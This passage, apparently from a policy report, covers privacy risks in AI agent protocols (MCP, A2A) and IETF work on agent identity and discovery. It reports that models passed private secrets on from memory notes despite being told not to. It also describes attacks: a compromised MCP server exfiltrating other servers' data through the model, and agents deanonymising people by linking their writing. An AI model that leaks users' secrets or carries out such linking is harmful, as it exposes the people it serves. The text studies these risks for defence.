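| Reads a sensitive file | 18 |
| Passes a sensitive file's contents to a reply or an outgoing request | 10 |

At most 53 servers, about one in 200, passed sensitive data to the model or to another company in a way the program could detect. Some of these transfers are normal. In one of the examples, a server puts its Brave search key in the header of a web request, which is how programs usually log in to such a service.

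The researchers checked 200 flagged servers by hand and found 8 false alarms. They also report no missed cases, but a sample drawn only from flagged servers could not have contained any. The 12.4% figure therefore includes a small proportion of false alarms and may omit an unknown number of missed cases. It measures what the code could expose, and nobody has shown that anyone took the data.

Most of the risk is in log files on the machine that runs the server. Companies often send the logs of many programs to one place, where an email address that two servers have logged becomes a join key. The trace identifiers that MCP has documented since July 2026 would make the rows even easier to match.

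### One hostile server

*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports experiments in which one compromised server captured data from all the other servers connected to the same agent, including every banking operation in the test. The paper calls this the weakest-link property, meaning that the data an agent can reach is only as safe as the least secure server connected to that agent.

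A bank's customer data can leak through the model even if the bank's MCP server has no flaws. MCP's rules on access tokens keep one server from logging in to another, but they do not govern what data the model passes between them. The telephone network has a similar weakness, since any of its thousand operators can query all the others. An agent connects to far fewer servers, however, and its owner chooses them. Disconnecting a rarely used server, or putting it in a separate zone as the NSA advises, therefore meaningfully reduces the risk.

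The finding also affects consent. When Lindqvist approves a weather tool, she is in effect relying on its developer's security to protect her bank payments, but the approval prompt mentions only the weather.

### One field at a time

The protocol can also reduce exposure. *Minimizing Data Exposure in Higher Education LLM Applications*, a Brandeis University study by Dong and Liebowitz, compared two designs for an AI academic adviser. In the usual design, the application sends the model a student's whole record with every question. In the other, the model starts with only the question and uses a separate MCP tool to fetch each field it selects. Each of 150 invented students asked whether they were on track to graduate in four years and whether they should consider changing their major.

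The researchers scored exposure by sensitivity, giving 3 points for a name, email address or student number, 2 for a grade average or credit total, and 1 for a major or class year. A full record scores 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 15, or 30 for the two questions. With single-field tools, the average fell by two thirds, to about 10.

Average answer quality also fell, from 4.98 to 3.16 on a scale of 1 to 5. Most of the loss came from the graduation question, where quality fell from about 4.97 to 2.14.

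The loss was probably avoidable. The model never fetched a name, email address or student number, which accounts for 18 of the 20 points saved. The other 2 points equal one missing grade average or credit total per student. Since these identifiers do not help predict whether a student will graduate, the loss probably came from the missing academic data or from the model's handling of separate tools. Dong and Liebowitz suspect that the model skipped fields it needed, but have not yet confirmed it. An application that withheld the three identifiers and sent the four academic fields together would score 12, and any developer could build that without MCP, although MCP adds a log of each field the model fetched.

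The score also adds up fields one by one, so it doesn't capture what they reveal together. A major, a class year, a credit total and a grade average to two decimal places would single out most students at a small college, much as birth date, sex and ZIP code single out most Americans. The same model gave the advice and graded it. Real student records also have far more than the experiment's seven fields.

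### Matching people by what they write

Withholding identifiers would be pointless if a language model could recognise people from what they write alone. The strongest evidence that it can comes from Lermen and colleagues, who matched Hacker News accounts to real people. Recall is the share of people such a method finds, and precision is the share of its answers that are right.

The researchers' web-searching agent reached 67% recall at 90% precision on 338 people. Their four-stage program reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision when searching about 89,000 accounts. It relied mainly on what people said about their jobs, studies and interests, and less on how they wrote. A larger pool of accounts offers limited protection. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68.3% among 1,000 accounts to 55.2% among 89,000, and the researchers roughly project 27% among 100 million.

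The amount of text matters more. In another test, the program matched Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to their comments in smaller ones. At 90% precision, it correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more.

Pairwise identifiers therefore offer little protection to someone who writes at length in two places under different names. They also do little to protect an assistant's chat history, which the host or the AI provider holds and which may contain years of a person's own words. Pairwise identifiers do protect short, structured records. In the TikTok researchers' experiment with failed payments, a language model would have had almost nothing to recognise the customer by if the account number had worked with only one server.

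Two companies that share a customer number can match a million people with one database query. The web-searching agent cost $1 to $4 per person, so the same job would cost $1 million to $4 million. If the agent did as well as it did on the 338, it would find about 670,000 people and name the wrong person about 74,000 times. The price will fall, but the errors are a problem for anyone acting on the results.

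People who write little can still leave traces. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how an agent can cheaply combine fragments of information from different platforms into one profile, and how public likes and follows can reveal political views that a person never wrote down. Web archives may also keep pages that someone has deleted.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of identifiers more directly. Many assistants now keep notes on earlier conversations. The paper used 288 cases in which a secret can be pieced together from separate conversations. For example, a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a programme code in another, and a directory entry in a third shows that the code means counselling at a particular clinic. Later the user asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list. With notes from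 six memory systems, the model stated the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, even though the task did not require it and the model had been instructed not to volunteer private facts.

In 207 of the cases, the researchers then took the names and identifier prefixes that recurred across records and replaced each occurrence with a different label. The service, place and date remained visible.

| What the model received | Secret stated, shared labels | Secret stated, separate labels |
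|---|---|---|
| Notes from the memory system A-Mem | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| Notes from the memory system MemGPT | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| The full conversations, item by item | 25.6% | 8.7% |

This is a small-scale version of a pairwise identifier, and it prevented more than half of the disclosures even though a language model was reading all the facts. But across all the cases, refusals rose from 7.2% to 14.1% with A-Mem and from 10.0% to 18.5% with MemGPT, and answers became less helpful on tasks that depended on what the records said. Yang and colleagues used invented users, a fairly small model for the main tests and other models as judges, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a commercial assistant.

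### What nobody has measured

Apart from the study by Lermen and colleagues, which used real people's posts, these experiments gave agents invented or planted data. No published study appears to have counted how often agents in daily use combine a person's records, or checked whether an employer, insurer or AI company has then used the result for another purpose. The known incidents are mostly security failures. Li and colleagues mention one at Asana, a project-management company, where a flaw in its MCP server exposed data from about 1,000 organisations.

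Secondary use of data is harder to observe than a break-in. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defines a compositional privacy harm as one that comes from a chain of steps, each lawful by itself and each necessary to the outcome. Suppose Lindqvist's assistant writes "clinic, Tuesday" in an expense note, the expense service shares its notes with an insurer as its terms allow, and the insurer raises her premium. An auditor who checked any one of these steps would find nothing wrong. In the hardest cases, no company ever holds all the data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, describes combining data in this way as the risk most specific to agents and the one least addressed by controls that check each step separately.

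*Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on an audit of what AI products let people switch off, and points out that neither MCP nor A2A has a privacy field. A user who opts out with one company therefore has no standard way to pass that choice along a chain of agents. The audit covers the settings and not what the companies do with the data, so it offers only indirect evidence of leaking.

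In the earlier cases, newspapers, lawsuits or regulators usually revealed the secondary use, often years after the data began to move. So the lack of a documented case two years after MCP's release is weak evidence either way. Better evidence would have to come from the logs of real assistants, which belong to the companies that run them.

### A draft list of 25 risks

MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks for AI systems, wants to make such measurements comparable. On 1 October 2026 it published the first draft of an Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 15-page draft in detail. The taxonomy sorts the ways an agent can mishandle personal information into 25 types across five domains. It also divides an incident into six stages, so that an investigator can work out how it began and whom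 it hurt.

The draft builds on Solove's taxonomy of privacy and on two frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the draft, agents should use only the data they need to do what the user intended. The working group warns that an agent can compromise privacy through its tools "even when their direct responses are secure", which fits the gap that *AgentLeak* found between final answers and internal messages.

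The draft is open for comment and is not binding. The group plans to turn it into benchmarks in 2027, which would let buyers compare assistants' leak rates for the first time. Laboratory tests can cover the early stages of an incident, but the final harm happens in an employer's or insurer's files, so studying it would require collecting reports of real cases.

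## Agent messages, identities and directories, 2025 and 2026

An MCP host can keep a person's sources apart only while the data stays with the host. Once the host passes a job to another company's agent, that company holds the contents of the request and any identifiers attached to it. The main standard for passing on jobs is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google gave to the Linux Foundation and which joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in 2026. Engineers have also proposed lasting identities for agents and directories where agents can find one another.

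### Cards, tasks and contexts

An A2A card describes an agent, how to reach it and how to log in. If a job takes time, the receiving agent opens a task with its own identifier and reports the task's status until it finishes. The results, such as a ticket or a report, are called artifacts and have identifiers too.

One goal may need several tasks, so A2A has a context identifier that agents working towards the same objective share. Parisa Foroughi described it this way in July 2026 at an IETF session on whether to start a group for agent protocols, according to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). A co-chair compiled the minutes with an AI agent from the note-takers' text and the chat, and marked the speakers' names as provisional.

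### One trip, three companies

Suppose M. Lindqvist has to attend a trade fair in Porto during fertility treatment. She asks her assistant to book a flight and a hotel and get a travel insurance quote. The assistant reads three companies' agent cards, opens a task with each, and answers their questions. The insurer needs her age and medical condition to give a quote, but not her name.

| What each company receives | Airline | Hotel | Insurer |
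|---|---|---|---|
| Context identifier | ctx-4c19 | ctx-4c19 | ctx-4c19 |
| Task identifier | t-802 | t-117 | t-356 |
| Traveller | M. Lindqvist, passport number | M. Lindqvist | Woman, aged 39 |
| Dates | 8 to 11 December | 8 to 11 December | 8 to 11 December |
| Details | Aisle seat | Fridge for medication | Fertility treatment |

The task identifiers are all different, so they can't be used to match records. The airline and the hotel could match theirs by name and dates anyway, so the context identifier adds little there, but it matters more for the insurer's quote. If 300 of the airline's passengers fly out and back on those days, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over 60 years, then sex, age and dates narrow the quote to two or three passengers. The context identifier narrows it to one, so anyone with both the airline's and the insurer's logs can link the treatment to a named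 passenger.

The assistant could avoid this by starting a separate context with each company, as an MCP host could with trace identifiers. That works as long as all messages go through the assistant, but companies' agents may also need to communicate directly. Supporters of a new protocol gave the July session the example of a business traveller who cancels the hotel and keeps the flight. If one agent has passed the job to a second, which has passed it to a third, the cancellation has to reach the right company several steps away. Each pair of companies could still use its own value, but every agent in the chain would then have to translate between values.

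### The case for lasting identities

A dispute may begin after the trip is over, when the context identifier is of little use. If the assistant has booked thirty rooms instead of one, the hotel wants to know who is responsible. Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol*, point out that agents often act with a person's credentials. A service then cannot tell the agent from the person, and its logs attribute everything to the person. At the July session, Naveed Ihsanullah said that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit trail is worth building only if it leads to a durable owner. Thomas Hardjono said that the American Bar Association was interested in ways to record who is legally liable for an agent.

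Lasting identities would also help against fraud. A hotel that blocks a dishonest agent gains little if the operator can immediately create another. If an attacker takes over an honest agent, every service that trusts it needs to find out quickly. Pamela Dingle warned at the session that granting an agent access is easy but revoking that access is hard.

Most of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless the author renews them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) favors reusing existing standards. It gives agents workload identifiers, the names companies already assign to their running programs, and uses them with OAuth, the standard that lets an application act for someone without her password. According to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a blog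 post by SecureW2, which sells certificate services, each agent must have exactly one workload identifier. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also proposes giving agents their own identities.

In a draft that expired in September 2026, Cao and Arango Gutierrez propose adding a registry that gives each agent an identifier. The registry stores the agent's public key with the identity of the person or organisation accountable for the agent. The agent signs every tool call, and a program between the agent and its tools checks the signature, then allows the call, refuses it or holds it until a person approves. The registry also announces when an agent has lost its registration. The accountable party's identifier may be an email address, which would work as a join key in any file that contains it, though the draft marks that part as unfinished.

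### A chain of records

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, proposes that every request include an Agent-ID and an Owner-ID. The Owner-ID would lead to the legal identity of the responsible person or company, and could be a national identity number where the law allows. Up to ten identifiers would describe each action, including identifiers for the session, the request and the rule that permitted the action. The agent would sign them together in a record that also contains a hash of its previous record.

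In a version simple enough to calculate by hand, a travel agency's agent multiplies the previous record's identifier by 7, adds the price, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder.

| Record | Price | Previous identifier | New identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight for M. Lindqvist | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Hotel for R. Patel | 310 | 240 | 993 |
| Insurance for A. Okafor | 45 | 993 | 17 |

If someone later changes Patel's price to 210, the identifier of that record becomes 893, which no longer matches the 993 stored in Okafor's record. With a real hash, it is practically impossible to find another price that gives the same identifier. The stored identifiers are useful evidence in a dispute because an operator cannot rewrite one entry without detection.

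But the chain also connects three unrelated customers. Someone checking Okafor's insurance can follow the links back to Patel's hotel and Lindqvist's flight, unless the agency restricts who may look up its records. Hood acknowledges that anyone with access to enough records could build a behavioural profile.

Hood also sees a conflict with the European right to have personal data erased. One of his remedies is to blank out the personal fields and keep the entry, but in a simple chain this changes the hash just as tampering does. To delete a field without breaking a link, the agent would have to hash personal fields separately and put only those hashes into the chain. Hood does not specify a mechanism.

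### A permanent registry

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes the most durable identity, an identifier that nobody can delete or give to another agent, even after the original agent stops operating. At the two strongest levels of assurance, each identity also needs its own physical security chip or token, certified by the manufacturer, so a fraudster who wants a thousand such identities has to buy about a thousand devices. Software-only agents can still join at a lower level, which every service can see.

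The identifier would meet several of the 1973 committee's tests for a universal identifier better than the Social Security number did, because it is unique and permanent and contains no information. Unlike the Social Security number, it belongs to an agent rather than a person. That difference matters a great deal for a delivery robot, but much less for an assistant that works for one person. Drake calls the identifier "intentionally a strong correlator" and accepts that it can indirectly expose information about a human user.

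The design limits some of the damage, because the registry does not need a central log of where an agent uses its identity and must not publish hardware fingerprints. But every service that an agent logs in to receives the same permanent value in the login token's subject field. In OpenID Connect, that field can instead hold a pairwise identifier, which differs between services.

Permanent identities are also of limited help with revocation. No administrator can cancel an identity, which protects an agent's owner from arbitrary decisions by a registry. A service can refuse a particular agent. Everyone can also stop trusting a company that registers agents, but its agents can then move to another. Drake runs such a company, 1id.com, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The system is at an early stage, and he has measured its newest method of enrolling hardware on only four chips.

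### How many people share an identifier

The standards consultant Heather Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so means for the people they act for. The privacy risk depends mostly on what the identifier names. Millions of people may share an identifier for the software or the company that runs it, but an identifier for one customer's copy of the assistant effectively identifies that customer.

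Identifying the company that runs the agent is enough to settle many disputes. The hotel that received thirty bookings could report the task identifiers and times to the assistant's operator, which could find the customer in its own logs. A signature proving which company sent the request would let the hotel do this and block dishonest operators. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes an IETF group called Web Bot Auth that is already working on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites. Relying on the operator has two weaknesses. The operator must keep honest logs and answer the hotel's questions, and a person who runs a home-made agent is both the operator and the only customer.

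None of the designs above makes pairwise identifiers the default. The nearest they come is a set of options.

| Proposal | What a service normally receives | Option for hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Arango Gutierrez | An identifier that stays the same when the agent's keys change | None in the basic design |
| Hood | The Agent-ID and Owner-ID | A pseudonymous owner, or several Agent-IDs under separate Owner-IDs |
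| Drake | The permanent identifier | A proof of a property, such as the level of assurance, without the identifier |

Hood's option would work much like Austria's sector numbers, with the platform that issues the identities taking the role of the Austrian authority. Drake leaves his option to other developers, who may not build it. His protection against fraud also hinders a more obvious remedy, which is to use a separate strong identity for each company. If one chip supports one identity, a person would need a separate chip for each company.

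The anonymous credentials that cryptographers proposed for the European wallet could resolve this conflict. A credential in the chip could produce one pseudonym for the hotel and an unrelated one for the insurer, so the two companies would have no common value to compare. Each company would see the same pseudonym every time the chip was used there. A fraudster with one chip would therefore have only one identity at each hotel, and a hotel could block the chip by blocking that identity. Unlike a permanent identifier, however, the pseudonym would not help a hotel warn others about a fraudster.

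Other developers focus on what an agent may do. Codemancers' *Agent Auth Protocol* describes replacing all-purpose API keys with permission for particular actions, subject to human approval. This limits the harm a hijacked agent can do, but two services can still match an assistant's activity if its host signs in to both with the same key, however narrow the permissions are.

### Searching for an agent

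Before Lindqvist's assistant can open a task, it has to find an agent that offers the service. A directory makes this easy, but it receives every search. *Privacy Considerations for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Iannone and Fressancourt, 2026) gives two examples of what searches can disclose. A medical agent that searches for cancer datasets may reveal something about a patient's health, and a company's agent that looks for computing power before a product launch may reveal the company's plans. The search discloses this information even if the searcher never contacts any of the agents it finds.

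The two Huawei engineers wrote their draft in May 2026 for a proposed IETF group on agent discovery. They followed the Internet Architecture Board's 2013 list of nine privacy threats and commented on four (surveillance, stored data, correlation and identification). The entries for the other five, including secondary use, read "TBD". So did the section on privacy versus auditability, which bears most directly on the interests of both the hotel and its guest. They had not yet answered the questionnaire in the 2013 guide either. The draft was due to expire in November, and no later version appears to have replaced it.

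Gaps are normal in a first version, and these engineers at least began the analysis before any protocol existed. They also suggested fixing the problem with private information retrieval, a technique from 1995 that lets someone fetch an entry without the directory learning which one.

Suppose two companies hold identical copies of a directory whose four entries are the numbers 14, 27, 35 and 52, and the assistant wants the third. It picks a random set of entries, say the first and the fourth, and asks one company for their sum, which is 66. It asks the other company for the sum of the same set plus the third entry, which is 101. The difference is 35, the entry it wanted. If the random set had already included the third entry, the assistant would have left it out of the second request and subtracted the other way round. Each company sees only a random set, so neither can tell which entry the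 assistant wanted unless they compare requests.

A random set contains half the entries on average, so in a directory of a million two-kilobyte cards, each company would have to read about a gigabyte for every search. Newer methods are more efficient, but Iannone and Fressancourt caution that someone still has to check whether they would work for a directory of the whole internet. The assistant also has to know which entry it wants, so it needs an index it can search locally.

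Moussa and Akhavain (2026), in *Gap Analysis and Applicability Statement for Discovery Protocols*, warn that attackers can copy open directories of agent cards and correlate search logs to profile organisations or guess their business plans. They recommend showing detailed cards only to parties with permission and handling logs carefully. They also plan to give each existing method of finding agents a single score from 0 to 3 for security, privacy and suitability combined. A method scores 2 if it meets one of the three criteria and could meet another with minor changes, so a directory with poor privacy could still score 2. Separate scores would be more useful to anyone choosing a directory.

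### The vote in Vienna

The IETF held a session in March 2026 to coordinate the many efforts on agent communication, including those at W3C, 3GPP and the Linux Foundation, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. In January, Raggett (2026) had told a W3C mailing list that, under a proposed charter, a working group was expected to start from A2A. By June the plan had changed. In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) asked for a group to design long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools, that would carry model context, tool results and chat messages. The group would also describe how existing standards for identity and permission fit together.

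Participants discussed the plan for two hours in Vienna on 23 July and then voted by show of hands.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Should it form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

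Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the supporters, noted that people who thought the scope incomplete might have voted that it was incorrect, which makes the result less contradictory than it looks. Ted Hardie wanted the group to work on passing context between companies instead of on sessions, and several others agreed that this was clearer. Stephen Farrell doubted that anyone knew how to pass complicated permissions around safely, and suggested waiting until somebody had shown that it worked. The votes were not binding, and the chairs took the scope back to a mailing list.

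A proposal for the discovery group had also come up in Vienna. The trade site Forkast reported that the IETF reviewed the charter and did not adopt it. According to the IETF notes of that session, area director Eric Vyncke told participants that the group could be ready in November if they settled the charter by September. It is unclear whether either group has since received a charter.

Work on identity moved faster because the IETF already had working groups for it. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that by December the framework Kasselman and colleagues had started, now called the AI Identity Management System, was in the IETF's working group on workload identity. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth group held extra meetings in September and planned more for October, partly to examine whether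 its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The November meeting in San Francisco included a session on tracing what agents do and who delegated the work to them. Two separate proposals for agent permissions are both called AAuth, and one of them, by Dick Hardt, has become an input to the OpenID Foundation's work.

W3C's work is at an earlier stage. Its AI Agent Protocol Community Group met in October and November 2025 (W3C mailing list index, *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject*, 2025). Community groups can publish reports, but these are not W3C standards and need not go through the wide review that W3C requires of its specifications. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a series of blog posts on agent identity, authentication and authorization. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the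 Future*, argued in August for a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October with principles for building one. The posts are not binding, but companies that sell to the US government tend to follow NIST's advice.

### Earlier choices in the new designs

The IETF's cookie rule of 1997 had a protective default that browser makers ignored. Several agent proposals start from the opposite default. Hood requires the Owner-ID on every request, and Drake puts the permanent identifier in every login token. These defaults would be easier to change now than later. When A2A reached version 1.0, its maintainers changed how messages represent their types and statuses, so that "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". This affects every program that reads the messages, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide, *A2A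 v1.0*. A rule that each company receives its own context identifier would have been a small addition to those changes. Companies that have just rewritten their software will be less willing to do it again.

Hardt's proposal brings back purposes in the form of a "mission", which describes the goal behind a whole series of an agent's interactions. A health network's purpose code only records the reason given for a request, but a mission can also limit what an agent may do, so that an assistant booking a trip could not open a bank account. This is an improvement because a service can refuse an action outside the mission without judging anyone's honesty. But a mission that reads "trip to Porto during fertility treatment" would reveal far more to the airline than it needs. At the July session Hardie recommended keeping the token that links a request to a mission separate from the token that authorises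 an action, which would let the airline check the permission without reading the reason. Nicholas Jones similarly suggested that trust in an agent's purpose could pass from one company to another without the requester's identity.

Another IETF group is working on a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content. The group does not try to enforce these preferences or check whether anyone respects them, so the system depends on voluntary compliance, like Do Not Track.

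The IETF has a stronger tradition of privacy review than the other bodies. Cullen Jennings of Cisco cited its rigour on security and privacy as a reason to do the work there. But agents already communicate through MCP and A2A, which belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. According to the chairs' slides for the July session, the IETF can coordinate with that work but "cannot direct it". A maintainer of MCP did propose a change to the charter, which suggests some willingness to cooperate.

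It is unclear whether companies would adopt an IETF protocol. Only 42 people in Vienna were willing to implement the protocols, compared with 137 who were willing to write or review drafts. MCP was about to drop its own sessions when the supporters proposed a new session layer. Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle sessions and context at scale, to rebuild on a new foundation. Earlier in the meeting, Suhas Nandakumar had pointed to dozens of agent frameworks that each connect in their own way and need custom code to join them. That is a good reason to adopt a common protocol, but it gives developers no reason to adopt one that protects privacy unless that protection is the default.
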